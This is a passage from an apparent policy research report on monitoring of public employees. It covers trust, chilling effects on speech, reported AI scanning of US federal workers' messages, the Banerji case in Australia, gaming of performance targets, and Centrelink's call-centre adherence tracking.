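Christer Flatøy and Jonas Lund-Tønnesen (2025) compared the public and private sectors in Norway. According to Kayas, they found that employees still largely felt trusted by management when they were monitored electronically. They suggested this was partly because Norway is a high-trust society, and partly because staff may see some monitoring as appropriate or helpful. Monitoring was still related to whether people intended to leave, so an agency that checked only whether its staff felt trusted could miss a reason people resign.

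Norway's high level of trust can't be the whole explanation, because Bernstrøm and Svare found lower felt trust under monitoring in the same country. The two studies may differ partly because the earlier one concerned monitoring and control in general and the later one electronic monitoring. They may also disagree less than they seem to, because in a sample of 3,015 a correlation of only about 0.04 is statistically significant, so a clear negative relationship can still be weak. Felt trust could be "relatively robust" and slightly lower at the same time.

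People may also feel trusted because they don't know they are being monitored, and that trust would be easy to lose if they found out. *Svenskarna minst övervakade i Europa* (2026), an article in the Swedish business publication Realtid, reports that 45 percent of Swedish employees say their employer checks their work digitally, the lowest share in Europe. SD Worx, a payroll company whose head in Sweden comments in the article, appears to have run the survey. According to earlier Swedish research cited in the article, considerably more managers use monitoring tools than their staff realise. The article also reports that Swedes are the most sceptical in Europe once they discover the monitoring.

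Conditions in Norway may be changing too. Nordic Labour Journal's *When new security measures threaten trust in workplace democracy* describes workplaces adopting background checks, surveillance and "vulnerability interviews", which used to be reserved for the armed forces, police and intelligence services. Results from when monitoring was lighter may not hold under these measures.

### Helping or catching out

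Studies may disagree partly because they mix two kinds of monitoring. Researchers call monitoring developmental when staff see it as meant to help them improve, and controlling when staff see it as meant to catch or punish them. Miao, Yin and colleagues (2024) studied this distinction among public employees in *Disentangling the impact of perceived electronic performance monitoring on employee burnout*, using psychological contract theory, which concerns the unwritten expectations that workers and employers have of each other. An agency that promises coaching and then uses the scores in a disciplinary case breaks the psychological contract, even if it breaks no rule.

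According to Kayas's summary of the study, public employees responded better to monitoring they saw as developmental than to monitoring they saw as controlling. The study measured burnout, which is related to trust but separate from it, since an exhausted official may still trust her manager. Guglielmo (2024) found a similar pattern in *Electronic Monitoring and the Role of Perceived Purpose*, a doctoral dissertation on remote workers in the United States. Monitoring was associated with lower motivation and satisfaction overall, but with higher motivation and satisfaction where workers saw it as developmental.

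Agencies could respond to these results by making monitoring developmental, but whether it counts as developmental depends on what staff believe. Someone who already trusts a manager will probably see a call-quality score as an offer of help, while a colleague who distrusts the same manager may see it as evidence for a future warning. If so, trust affects how staff see the purpose of monitoring as much as that purpose affects trust, and a new policy document will do little in an office where staff no longer trust managers. A transport director at Council Delta thought that staff are very hard to win back once they believe monitoring is about control.

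Schlund and Zitek avoided part of this problem in their telephone sales experiment by telling participants what the monitoring was for. But the participants were imagining a job, so they had no history with a manager to affect how they saw the stated purpose.

### Does monitoring breed the distrust it responds to?

Critics of monitoring often describe a cycle. A manager who doubts that staff are working introduces monitoring. Staff take it as a sign of distrust and trust the manager less, and some look for ways around it. The manager takes the evasion as proof that the doubts were justified and adds more monitoring. Kayas finds support in earlier research for the first two steps, that low trust leads managers to monitor and that monitoring erodes employees' trust in them.

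Managers' distrust plausibly leads them to monitor staff, but this does not explain all monitoring. Alge and Ballinger (2002), in *The Effects of Dependence and Trust*, examined how a manager's trust in subordinates, and dependence on them, affects the decision to monitor them electronically. In government, though, the person who makes that decision may never have met the staff. Auditors, ministers and central departments all ask for data, and a supervisor may pass on weekly figures while trusting the team completely. Staff may still see the monitoring as a sign of distrust, even though distrust did not prompt it.

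The second step has the most data, but the data are mostly correlations. As with the findings on stress, monitored staff may have different jobs from unmonitored staff, and distrustful people may notice monitoring more. Differences between jobs alone can produce a large gap in trust. For example, an agency might have 100 people in a call centre and 100 in a policy branch, and monitoring might have no effect on their trust. Call-centre staff rate their trust in management at 3 out of 5 because of low pay and unpredictable shifts, and policy staff rate theirs at 4. If the agency monitors 80 of the call-centre staff and 20 of the policy staff, average trust is 3.2 among monitored staff and 3.8 among unmonitored staff.

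| | Monitored | Not monitored |
|---|---|---|
| Call centre | 80 people, average trust 3.0 | 20 people, average trust 3.0 |
| Policy branch | 20 people, average trust 4.0 | 80 people, average trust 4.0 |
| Whole agency | average trust 3.2 | average trust 3.8 |

Across the whole agency, monitored staff trust management 0.6 points less than unmonitored staff do, although monitoring did not change anyone's trust. Researchers can correct for this by comparing people in similar jobs, but only for the job differences they measured.

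Employers seem to monitor staff unevenly. Kayas reports that Anja-Kristin Abendroth, Charlotte Schröder and Sophie-Charlotte Meyer (2026) found that employees with more resources in their jobs and organisations are partly shielded from more invasive monitoring, including monitoring that is tied to performance evaluation or feels constant. *Digital Monitoring and Job Satisfaction* (Meyer, Schröder and Abendroth, 2026) found that employees who felt constantly watched were less satisfied with their jobs. The relationship was somewhat stronger among people with little autonomy, though the evidence for that difference was limited. People with the least control over their work may therefore get the most intrusive monitoring and also mind it more. Both patterns would make monitored staff look less trusting in a survey, but only the second would mean that monitoring caused the difference.

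Surveys of employees can't test the rest of the cycle, because it depends on what managers conclude when staff react badly. Researchers would have to survey managers and their staff more than once and match the answers. Repeated surveys of the same people would at least show whether trust fell before or after monitoring began, though another change at the same time, such as a restructure or a new director, could still have caused the fall.

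A staggered rollout to randomly chosen offices could measure the effect of monitoring on trust as well as on performance. The agency would ask staff how far they trust their managers, and managers how far they trust their staff, before the rollout and again six and twelve months later. If trust fell further in the first offices than in those still waiting, the likely cause would be the monitoring or the way the agency introduced it. The agency could then record whether managers in the first offices asked for more monitoring, to test whether the cycle continues.

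A second experiment could test how much the rules on using the data affect trust. Every office would get the same dashboard, but half of them, chosen at random, would also get a written commitment that nobody will use the data for discipline. To help staff answer the trust questions honestly, a university or another outside body should collect the replies on a system that the agency doesn't monitor.

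## Does monitoring discourage public employees from speaking up?

Monitoring probably discourages some public employees from speaking up, but nobody appears to have measured how many. Experiments on the general public suggest that people become slightly more cautious online when reminded that others may be watching. Evidence about public employees comes mostly from news reports and court cases, which rarely include what people chose not to say.

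### Messages that nobody sends

Officials speak up when they tell a supervisor that a policy is failing, report corruption to a watchdog, join a union campaign or criticise the government in their own time. A chilling effect occurs when people give up lawful speech or conduct because someone may be watching. According to *Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online*, the legal scholar Frederick Schauer described it in 1978 as an "act of deterrence" in which fear and uncertainty discourage people from using their rights. When an access log stops a clerk from selling tenants' addresses, that is not a chilling effect, because the sale would be a crime.

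Suppose the case worker at the imagined housing agency notices that a new form letter gives tenants 14 days to appeal, when the law gives them 28. A year ago she would have sent a blunt message to the team chat. Now she believes software rates messages for tone, so she sends nothing. Two colleagues who spotted the same mistake also stay silent. Her managers see no complaints and conclude the letter is fine.

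Researchers, like managers, have difficulty detecting self-censorship because unsent messages leave no record. *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) collects other legal scholars' doubts about whether such effects can be proven. Daniel Solove points out that nobody can know for certain what people would have said if the government had left them alone. Researchers can ask people whether they held back, but accepting their answers without other evidence would let anyone claim to have been chilled. Schauer, who helped develop the theory of chilling effects, thought its assumptions about behaviour were "most likely unprovable".

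American judges have been sceptical too. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), a challenge to the US Army's collection of data on civilians, the Supreme Court held that a "subjective" chill was no substitute for a specific harm or the threat of one.

### How researchers have tried to measure it

One way to study the effect of monitoring is to compare behavior before and after many people learn of it at once. In June 2013, leaks by Edward Snowden, a former US intelligence contractor, revealed that the National Security Agency was monitoring internet use on a huge scale. Penney counted monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects from January 2012 to August 2014. Average monthly views fell about 19 percent, from about 2.78 million before the revelations to 2.25 million afterwards.

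Other events also affected these figures. Views jumped in November 2012 and July 2014, when Israel was fighting Hamas in Gaza, so Penney analysed the data with and without those months. The study had no true control group, because the news could have affected everyone online. Penney did compare the 48 articles with other groups of Wikipedia articles, including the most popular ones, which helps to rule out a general decline in traffic. But the study measured what anonymous people read, which is very different from what employees say.

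Experiments can provide the missing control group. In *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication*, Festic, Büchi and colleagues (2026) sent 827 Swiss internet users a notification and a news article every three days for six weeks. Each time, participants randomly received either a version about the tracking of personal data or one on the same subject that left the tracking out. For example, one article covered new abortion bans in American states, and its counterpart covered women deleting period-tracking apps because they feared how others might use the data. Participants then rated how comfortable they would feel sharing an opinion on the subject online.

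Comfort was 0.17 points lower on a five-point scale after the articles about tracking than after the other version. The odds that participants felt comfortable searching for information on the subject were 13 percent lower, and the odds that they felt comfortable disclosing something personal were 23 percent lower. These effects are small, but the tracking articles also raised people's sense of being watched only slightly, by less than 0.1 points from an average that was already about 3.7 out of 5. In focus groups, participants said that they trusted the university and that they held back more in daily life than in the study.

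Someone whose manager can read her messages gets a much stronger reminder, from a person with influence over her pay and career. The effect at work could therefore be larger, though the Swiss study can't show that. People who happened to receive more of the tracking articles did not end up clearly less comfortable overall, which suggests that much of the reaction is temporary. Some earlier studies found little or no effect. Festic and colleagues list an experiment in which teaching 500 Austrian students about data collection did not significantly change their behaviour, and a study of a German law against online hate speech, which found few signs of self-censorship on Facebook.

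*How social context can change perceptions of electronic performance monitoring* (2025), a summary by the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg (FAU), describes an experiment in Germany in which 886 people responded to scenarios about monitoring at work. When managers could see the data, participants felt that the system invaded their privacy more, were more anxious about evaluation and accepted the system less. Anxiety about evaluation could plausibly keep people quiet, but the study did not measure whether they would speak up.

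Whistleblowing surveys ask public officials whether they have seen wrongdoing, whether they reported it and what happened next. A. J. Brown of Griffith University led a survey of more than 7,000 Australian public officials, published in 2008. About a fifth of those who had reported wrongdoing said that managers or colleagues treated them badly afterwards. Fear of such treatment can keep people quiet whether or not software monitors them, and the survey is too old to cover AI-driven monitoring. It also relies on staff admitting that they saw wrongdoing and did not report it.

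There is very little direct evidence on monitored public employees. Kayas found no self-censorship at Council Delta, but interviewed only staff who agreed to take part. Farthing and colleagues warn that monitoring can stop workers from joining a union or speaking freely, even outside work. This is plausible, but it is a warning and not a measured effect. Better tools for measuring such effects are becoming available. *Development and validation of the chilling effects in media scale* (2026) presents a tested questionnaire, though for media users. An agency that tests monitoring in randomly chosen offices could add a version for public servants to its staff survey.

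### The United States in 2025

In early 2025, American federal employees had reason to think that their employer was using AI to read what they wrote. President Donald Trump had assigned Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla, to shrink the federal workforce, and Musk led a team called the Department of Government Efficiency, or DOGE. Journalists reported that the team used AI on staff emails and messages in three ways, and the evidence for each differs.

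The best-documented case concerns replies to "Fork in the Road", an email that offered deferred resignation to staff across government in late January. According to an extract in beSpacific's *DOGE Used a Meta AI Model to Review Emails From Federal Workers*, WIRED saw materials showing that DOGE affiliates at the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, tested and used Meta's language model Llama 2 to review and classify the replies. This was far less intrusive than reading messages between colleagues, because staff had sent the replies to the office themselves and sorting a large volume of mail is ordinary clerical work.

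The second case began on 22 February, when the same office asked federal workers to list what they had done the previous week in about five bullet points. Musk had posted on X that he would treat silence as a resignation. The NBC News report *DOGE will use AI to assess the responses of federal workers* cites three sources who expected a language model to read the replies and determine whose work was "mission-critical". They said this was why the email asked workers not to send links or attachments.

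The email, the deadline and Musk's threat are on record, but the reported plan to use AI comes from unnamed sources. The personnel office did not immediately answer when NBC asked whether people would review the replies, and the White House declined to comment. Musk wrote that staff only had to "type some words and press send" to pass, and a test that simple would not need a language model.

Agencies gave their staff conflicting instructions about replying. The Justice Department told employees that they did not need to reply, and that the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) had said replies were voluntary and not replying would not count as resigning. The health department first directed staff to answer, then passed on the new guidance and warned that "malign foreign actors" might read what they wrote. A week later the government began sending another email, as Megerian, Gomez Licon and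 Lee (2025) reported in *Federal workers start to get a new email demanding their accomplishments*. OPM formally ended the weekly emails in August 2025.

The third report was the most serious, but it has the weakest support. According to two people who spoke to Reuters in April, Trump appointees at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had told managers that DOGE was using AI to monitor communication apps, including Microsoft Teams, for language hostile to Trump or Musk. A third source said that staff "have been told" DOGE was looking for such language. According to KSL's *Musk's DOGE using AI to snoop on federal workers, sources say*, which carries the Reuters story, reporters could not confirm that anyone had put the AI into use. The sources were repeating what they or others had heard from officials.

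After Reuters published its report, the EPA said that it was looking at AI to improve efficiency but denied using it for the personnel decisions it was making with DOGE. In its statement, the agency did not say whether it used AI to monitor staff. The White House, DOGE and Musk did not respond to Reuters.

Other outlets stated the claim with more certainty as they repeated it. Fortune's headline, *Musk’s DOGE reportedly deploys AI to monitor federal workers for anti-Trump sentiment* (Ivanova, 2025), kept the word "reportedly", but the summary below it stated as fact that the DOGE team was scanning employees' communications. A federal worker who read only the summary would have had no reason to doubt the claim.

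The belief that they are being monitored can discourage employees from speaking up even if the software doesn't exist. One source told Reuters that a manager had warned staff, "Be careful what you say, what you type and what you do." That warning gave staff good reason to be careful, whether or not a model was scanning Teams. They would also have had trouble checking, because the monitoring would be invisible to the person typing. A keyword search could find every message that mentions Musk, and a language model could also pick out hostile messages that name nobody.

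The reports also contain a little evidence that staff were afraid. EPA managers had written model replies to the weekly email to help their staff, and an employee who passed two of them to NBC asked it not to publish them in full for fear of reprisal. Yet that employee talked to a reporter, and Reuters interviewed nearly 20 people who knew about DOGE's operations. Monitoring may lead some staff to complain to journalists instead of on office systems, so that managers hear about problems later, from the news.

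The reports prompted demands for information. Democracy Forward, a legal advocacy group, opened an investigation into the use of AI in the workforce cuts, according to Common Dreams. Unions and other groups already suing over mass firings added a claim that the government had not followed the proper procedure for the weekly email. In a separate lawsuit over access to DOGE's records, a federal judge ordered the team on 10 March to start handing documents to an ethics watchdog, which said in early April that it had received none.

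### Comcare v Banerji

Australian public servants have less legal freedom to criticise the government than other citizens do. The High Court, Australia's highest court, upheld the main restriction on federal staff in *Comcare v Banerji* (2019). Michaela Banerji worked in the federal immigration department and tweeted as @LaLegale, without giving her real name or her job. She posted more than 9,000 tweets, at least one in working hours. Many criticised the department, its staff, or the immigration policies of both the government and the opposition. A tribunal later described some as "intemperate, even vituperative".

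She was identified through complaints, not monitoring software. An employee of the department complained in March 2012, but the official who reviewed the complaint found too little in it for a formal investigation. The department investigated after a more detailed complaint in May. It found that she had breached the Australian Public Service (APS) Code of Conduct, which required staff to uphold the service's apolitical character and good reputation "at all times", and dismissed her in September 2013.

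The case reached the courts as a workers' compensation claim, in which Banerji said the dismissal had aggravated a psychological condition. Comcare, the federal workers' compensation agency, refused to pay because the law excludes injuries caused by "reasonable administrative action taken in a reasonable manner". Both sides agreed that the tribunal had to decide only whether the implied freedom of political communication made the dismissal unreasonable. The tribunal found for Banerji in 2018, and Comcare appealed.

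Australia's constitution contains no general guarantee of free speech. The High Court has inferred the implied freedom from the sections that provide for elected government, reasoning that voters can't choose a parliament properly if laws stop them from discussing politics. The freedom limits the laws parliament can pass but gives nobody a personal right to speak. All seven judges found for Comcare. The four who wrote jointly said the tribunal should have asked how the law affected political communication as a whole, rather than how much the code restricted Banerji.

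Comcare accepted that the code restricted political communication, so the court had to decide whether the restriction was justified. The joint judgment first asked whether the law had a legitimate purpose, and held that maintaining an apolitical public service was clearly one. It then applied a proportionality test with three parts:

- **Suitability.** A rule against conduct that damages the service's reputation is a rational way to keep the service apolitical.
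- **Necessity.** Banerji argued that parliament could have exempted anonymous comments. The judges answered that anonymous authors are often found out, as she was, and that criticism of an official's own department can harm its reputation even if nobody ever identifies the author.
- **Balance.** Penalties ran from a reprimand to dismissal, had to fit the seriousness of the breach, and were open to review.

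The court did not decide whether Banerji's dismissal was too harsh. She had not argued that it would be if the code was valid, and the judges said it was too late to raise the point. A public servant who posts one mild criticism could still challenge a dismissal as unfair. The Australian Government Solicitor's *Legal update no. 279* (2019) advises agencies that anonymous comments and comments made outside work can breach the code "in some circumstances".

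Uncertainty about which comments breach the code may itself keep people quiet. The answer depends on factors such as the employee's seniority, the comment's tone, how widely it spreads and how close its subject is to the employee's work, and few people could weigh all of these before posting. Justice Edelman, who agreed with the result, wrote that the code "casts a powerful chill over political communication" and called the line between acceptable and unacceptable comment "ill-defined". Pender (2019), in *“A powerful chill”?*, argues that a sensible public servant will therefore stay well away from the line and say nothing.

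Pender also objects that the code is one-sided. Official guidance at the time said that criticising your own agency would almost always breach it, while positive comments were fine. The judges relied on the right to challenge an unfair dismissal, but senior public servants and people in their first six months on the job do not have that right.

Better search tools change how the rule works in practice, although the judgment does not concern AI. Banerji's tweets came to light because someone at work complained twice. At five seconds each, a person would need about 12 hours to read 9,000 tweets. A language model could sort them by subject and tone at little cost, and an agency could do the same for any public account linked to an employee. It could also look for such links by comparing the wording of anonymous posts with staff emails, although a wrong match would put an innocent person under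 investigation. The rule would be the same as in 2012, but more employees would expect to be caught, and cautious ones would avoid even comments that the code allows.

The court considered whether parliament could restrict what public servants publish. It did not consider how an employer may find out who wrote something, so the decision does not give agencies general permission to search. Laws on notice and privacy govern that question. The case also did not concern complaints between colleagues in a private chat, which the public does not see unless someone leaks them.

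### Reasons to watch, and records that protect

Some monitoring of officials is easy to defend. According to the joint judgment, whichever party governs needs to trust the public service to give impartial advice and carry out its policies. A housing minister who suspects that senior officials attack the government under false names may stop asking them for frank advice and rely on political staff instead. Access logs also help agencies protect information that could endanger people if it leaked, such as the address of a woman hiding from a violent partner.

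The argument from impartiality has limits, though. The High Court described a service that carries out government policy whatever its members privately believe, and the code governs how they behave. An official who dislikes a policy but administers it fairly complies with the code. A model that scores private messages for hostility to the government would flag her, but the agency would learn little about how she treats the public.

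Records can also help people who report wrongdoing. If a manager deletes complaints before an inspection, an audit trail (a log of who created, opened or changed each record) may show who did it and when. A whistleblower can then tell an investigator where to look instead of copying confidential files, which could be illegal. If her managers call her work poor after she reports them, older performance records may show otherwise, much as records at Council Delta cleared a colleague of an unfair complaint.

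Critics of DOGE complained, among other things, about a lack of records. One person told Reuters that the team communicated on Signal, an app that can delete messages automatically. Kathleen Clark, who studies government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, said using Signal would be unlawful if the team did not copy every message to federal files. Record-keeping rules restrict senior officials as well as their staff, which is a good reason not to treat all monitoring as a threat to free speech.

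The same audit trail can expose a whistleblower. Suppose a newspaper quotes an internal memo from an agency with 4,000 employees, and the log shows that six people opened the memo that week. A manager looking for the source can narrow the search to six suspects without using AI. Staff who know this may decide not to report anything. An agency can reduce the risk by running its reporting channel outside its own monitored systems and by allowing only an independent investigator to search the logs after a disclosure. It can also record every search of the logs, so that a whistleblower who suspects her managers of trying to identify her has evidence to cite.

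## How do staff behave when they are judged by numbers?

Staff who know they are judged by a number can improve it without improving their work. Researchers call this gaming, and it can harm the service the number is meant to measure. Gaming is easier to document than self-censorship because it leaves odd patterns in the records, such as a cluster of ambulance arrivals just inside a deadline. Some of the best evidence from government comes from English hospitals. The most detailed Australian case is Centrelink, the welfare payments service, where much of the evidence comes from a union and anonymous staff.

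### Why measured work crowds out the rest

In 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical relationships tend to break down once policymakers use them for control. In monetary policy, growth in the money supply had tracked spending fairly well, but when governments tried to use it to control spending, banks and borrowers changed their behaviour and the link weakened. People now apply Goodhart's law to any measure that becomes a target. For example, average call length may be a fair guide to how a call centre is running until staff try to reduce it. Then some calls are short because the caller had a simple question, and others because the call-taker wanted to hang up.

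Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom modeled this problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), with a worker who has several tasks and an employer who can measure only some of them. Suppose the case worker at the imagined housing agency can put her attention into keeping calls short, which the dashboard records, or into getting the advice right, which it doesn't, and both tire her equally. If only short calls improve her rating, she gains most by putting all her attention into speed. She would divide it between the two only if both were rewarded equally. The employer can't reward accuracy it doesn't see, so it can make the rewards equal only by rewarding neither. Holmström and Milgrom proved that a fixed salary is then better than any performance pay, as long as the employer needs both tasks done and the worker would do a reasonable amount of work without the incentive.

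They also covered tasks that compete only partly. If the measure is perfectly reliable, the best reward for speed is then

B₁ − s × B₂

where B₁ is the value to the employer of a little more attention to speed, B₂ is the value of a little more attention to accuracy, and s is how much attention accuracy loses when speed gains one unit. If speed is worth 10, accuracy is worth 20 and s is 0.4, the reward should be 10 − 8 = 2, a fifth of what an employer who ignored accuracy would offer. If s were above 0.5, the answer would be negative, and the employer would do better to discourage speed. Holmström and Milgrom's full formula cuts the reward further when the measure is noisy. Call length is noisy, since it depends heavily on who happens to ring.

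A target can help when doing one task well also improves another. A case worker who learns the eviction rules well gives better advice and gives it faster, so rewarding speed can improve accuracy too. This reasoning comes from a model of pay. Public servants are more likely to face a warning or a poor rating, but the threat of a warning also gives them a reason to work faster.

### Ten calls

Suppose a case worker takes ten calls in a morning. Six are simple and last 6 minutes each, and four are complex and last 25 minutes each, so her average is 13.6 minutes per call. Her supervisor asks her to lower the average, so she ends each complex call after 8 minutes. Three of those four callers still have their problem, so they call back, and each gets the full 25 minutes from one of her colleagues.

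| | Calls | Total minutes | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| She gives each caller the time needed | 10 | 136 | 13.6 |
| She cuts complex calls short (her calls only) | 10 | 68 | 6.8 |
| She cuts complex calls short (with the three repeat calls) | 13 | 143 | 11.0 |

On the dashboard, the call handler's average call time has halved and the agency's has fallen by about a fifth. But the agency has spent 7 more minutes on the same ten people, and three of them have queued twice. It also appears busier because it answered 13 calls instead of 10. The colleague who took the repeat calls now has the worst average in the team, even though he solved the problems.

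If just two callers had rung back, the agency would have saved 18 minutes. The saving could mean two callers got what they needed in 8 minutes or that they gave up, and a dashboard of call times shows the same numbers in both cases.

### Hitting the target in English hospitals

*What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006), by Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood, examines how whole organisations game targets. From 2001 to 2005, the government rated each hospital and ambulance trust in England from zero to three stars, largely on whether it met its targets. Chief executives of failing trusts risked losing their jobs.

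Many numbers improved a great deal. In 2002, 23 percent of emergency patients spent more than four hours in the department, but by the spring of 2004 only 5.3 percent did. Bevan and Hood also collected evidence of gaming. Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside because the four-hour clock started only when patients came inside. Ambulance services had to reach most life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and inspectors found evidence that about a third of the services had "corrected" some response times to fall under that limit. Bristol Eye Hospital met its target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target did not cover. A parliamentary committee heard that at least 25 patients lost some of their sight as a result.

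The Bristol case fits the multitask model closely, since new and returning patients competed for the same doctors and only one group counted toward the target. The altered ambulance times are a simpler case, because changing a record takes no effort away from other work but gives managers false information. Bevan and Hood could not say how much of the overall improvement was real, since nobody had systematically audited the data. They suggested independent checks and less predictable measures.

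Later research was more favorable to the targets. Steven Kelman and John Friedman (2009) looked for several kinds of distortion from the four-hour target, including worse care elsewhere in the hospital, and found no evidence of them. Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye estimated in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* that the target reduced deaths among affected patients by about 14 percent. One likely reason is that emergency patients need prompt care, which waiting time measures fairly directly. Call length is a weaker measure of what callers need, since a short call is good only if it answers the question.

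### Breaking other rules

Monitoring can also lead people to break rules that the employer is not tracking. Since December 2017, most American truck drivers have had to use an electronic logging device, which connects to the engine and records driving time using fixed rules and no AI. The electronic logs are harder to alter than the old paper ones. *Unintended Responses to IT-Enabled Monitoring*, by Alex Scott, Andrew Balthrop and Jason Miller, compares small trucking firms with large ones, most of which already had the devices. Drivers followed the limits on driving hours more often, but small firms had more violations for speeding and other unsafe driving, and crashes did not fall.

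The regulator wanted rested drivers and fewer crashes, but it measured driving hours, which are legally limited to 11 per shift. A 640-mile trip takes 11 hours and 38 minutes at 55 miles an hour, and a driver with a paper log could leave out the extra 38 minutes. With an electronic log, the driver can stop short of the destination and perhaps lose money, or drive at 60 and arrive in 10 hours and 40 minutes.

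For *Stripped of Agency* (2023), Chase Thiel and colleagues surveyed just over 100 American employees. Those who were monitored at work were more likely to report taking unapproved breaks, ignoring instructions, working slowly on purpose and stealing. Employers might monitor more where misconduct is already common, so the researchers also ran an experiment. They gave about 200 other employees tasks with a chance to cheat, and the half who were told they were under electronic monitoring cheated more.

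Thiel and colleagues think that monitored people feel less responsible for what they do. In their experiment, monitored participants were more likely to see whoever was in charge of the monitoring as responsible for their behaviour, though the effect was weaker when they felt fairly treated. A case worker who hangs up on a tenant after 8 minutes to meet a target might similarly tell herself that the agency set it. The experiment was short and not specific to government, and the average link between monitoring and counterproductive behaviour across many studies is small. But the experiment suggests that a target can make a shortcut easier to excuse as well as more rewarding.

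### Centrelink's codes

Call-centre staff at Centrelink, part of the Australian federal agency Services Australia, choose an "auxiliary code" whenever they stop taking calls, with different codes for a meeting, a five-minute break from the screen and a 15-minute tea break. A team leader can see the codes in real time. The Guardian article *Centrelink staff claim toilet breaks are being timed by management in crackdown* (Basford Canales, 2024) reports that the system flags anyone who doesn't change the code back in time as "non-adherent". The agency internally calls the seconds and minutes that follow "customer lost time".

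This is a measure of adherence, the call-centre term for how closely a worker's logged status matches the scheduled one. Software can calculate it by subtraction. Anonymous staff told Basford Canales that managers warned and performance-managed people for as little as 30 minutes of lost time in a month. That is about 90 seconds per working day, or a third of one percent of a seven-and-a-half-hour day. Someone who changed the code 15 seconds late six times a day would lose that much time.

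Centrelink callers waited an average of 32 minutes in July and August 2023, up from 18 minutes a year earlier. The phone system also played 2.8 million "congestion messages", which tell callers about online services and then end the call, up from 1.7 million in the same months of 2022. The average waiting time excludes these callers because they never reach the queue. Two staff members said managers pressed them to keep strictly to their breaks, resolve queries quickly and steer callers towards online services.

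In February 2024, Services Australia's deputy chief executive, Jarrod Howard, confirmed to senators that team leaders received reports on non-adherence and that a dashboard tracked performance outliers (The Canberra Times, *Services Australia executives questioned on timed bathroom breaks*). He denied that the agency punished people for going to the toilet, and pointed out that managers couldn't know the reason for a break without asking, but said team leaders might coach staff who stayed in a code longer than expected. Senator David Pocock said staff had told him that offices wrote people's lost minutes on whiteboards, and that some staff did their training at lunch to make up time (Johnson, 2024, *Services Australia boss dumps on 'time fraud' for toilet break claims*). The chief executive, David Hazlehurst, called such shaming unacceptable if it was happening and promised to look into it.

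In late January, a member of the public asked Services Australia for documents about its decision to monitor breaks. The agency replied in *Your Freedom of Information Request* (2024) that it had no system for monitoring breaks, only a workforce management system with schedules and codes. The reply is accurate in that nobody appears to have built software for the purpose, but if staff enter a code when a break starts and another when it ends, the workforce system records how long the break lasted.

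Adherence is also a poor measure of effort. A call-taker who changes her code on time and then does nothing counts as adherent, but she would not if she spent two extra minutes calming a colleague after an abusive call. Some staff said they skipped toilet breaks, which improves the figure. Scientific American mentions workers elsewhere who tap their keyboards now and then to look busy while reading a book at lunch.

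### What the union said, and the agency's reply

The Community and Public Sector Union was concerned about reports that the agency circulated leaderboards of the "worst" performers on customer lost time, according to Basford Canales. The union's national secretary, Melissa Donnelly, said senior managers' default was to "monitor and micromanage". She saw this as continuing the culture behind robodebt, an unlawful scheme that used automated calculations to demand repayments from welfare recipients.

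The agency's spokesperson replied that its call centres work to a schedule so that callers get timely service, and that it was committed to a healthy workplace. Bill Shorten, the minister responsible, sounded closer to the union. His spokesperson said ministers could not make such management decisions, but that Shorten's experience as a union official had led him to think excessive line management was counterproductive.

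Services Australia did poorly in the staff census, an annual survey of federal public servants. Of the nearly 27,000 staff who answered, 53 percent believed the agency cared about their health and wellbeing, and 33 percent wanted to leave their role within a year. The agency ranked 96th out of 100. These results don't show how much of the discontent came from monitoring, or whether staff gamed their performance figures.

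In August 2023, union members stopped entering the codes as part of a campaign for higher pay across the public service, The Canberra Times reported. Managers could no longer see what staff were doing, because the measure relies on staff to enter the data. The CPSU then called a one-hour strike for 15 August over the agency's proposals on rostering, performance management and call monitoring. The union said staff would lose the right to written notice before managers monitored their calls, and the right to ask for a limit on the number of calls or the period. It also said plans for staff who fell short of expectations would be cut from ten weeks to four. The agency's general manager, Hank Jongen, called the proposed changes minimal and denied that they removed any entitlements.

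### What has changed since

The two sides settled on a new enterprise agreement, the contract that sets pay and conditions for the agency's staff. About 80 percent of staff voted, and 93.4 percent of the votes were in favour, according to the CPSU's *Service wide bargaining success continues*.

Under the Services Australia (2024) agreement for 2024 to 2027, staff keep the right to written notice before a fixed period of extra call monitoring. Managers must assess performance using a range of measures, "not limited to adherence or call monitoring", that are realistic and within the employee's control. Team leaders can still raise lost minutes every week, and no published figures show whether this practice has eased.

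The agreement also allows quality checkers to assess only a fixed number of calls, chosen at random. Services Australia's *Quality Contact Framework* sets the number at one to three in each "settlement period", the agency's recurring cycle for this work. Staff with no failures in their last six checks usually have one call checked, those with one failure have two, and new starters and those with more failures have three. Checking more than the required number breaches the agreement unless the employee has had written notice.

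According to Services Australia's *Quality Call Framework quality checking*, a human checker scores a call by opening the recording in Verint, a commercial call-recording system, and answering yes-or-no questions under five standards. One standard is whether the call resolved the caller's problem, which helps offset the pressure for speed. Staff can dispute a result, and other assessors check the checkers' work.

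### Does AI score Centrelink calls?

Services Australia has published nothing that shows whether AI scores its staff's calls. Its *Call and screen recording* (2025) describes a system that records contact-centre calls automatically and keeps them for seven years. The document requires random selection for quality checks and does not mention automated scoring, but the agency blacked out parts of it before release.

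Services Australia's *Automation and Artificial Intelligence Transparency Statement*, dated October 2025, lists broad categories of AI use, such as "analytics for insights" and "workplace productivity". Call scoring could fit under either. Services Australia had not substantially changed the statement by May 2026. The agency uses voiceprints to confirm who is calling. Voice technology has been a sensitive subject there since 2015, when the union objected to a planned biometric monitoring system, according to Biometric Update's *Australia's Human Services workers protest against planned voice biometrics monitoring*.

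In February 2026 the agency told the Minister's Independent Advisory Board (2026) that it was introducing AI tools for staff and consulting them about it. Information Age's *Can you do my tax?* (2026) reported that deputy chief executive Jonathon Thorpe said in September that AI could work in the background to help staff inform the public, and that the agency was looking at this as it transformed its contact centre. An assistant that helps during a call usually needs a transcript of it, and a manager could later have software grade the same transcript. If a person who checks four calls instead of three breaches the agreement, using a model to assess all of an individual's calls would presumably breach it too.

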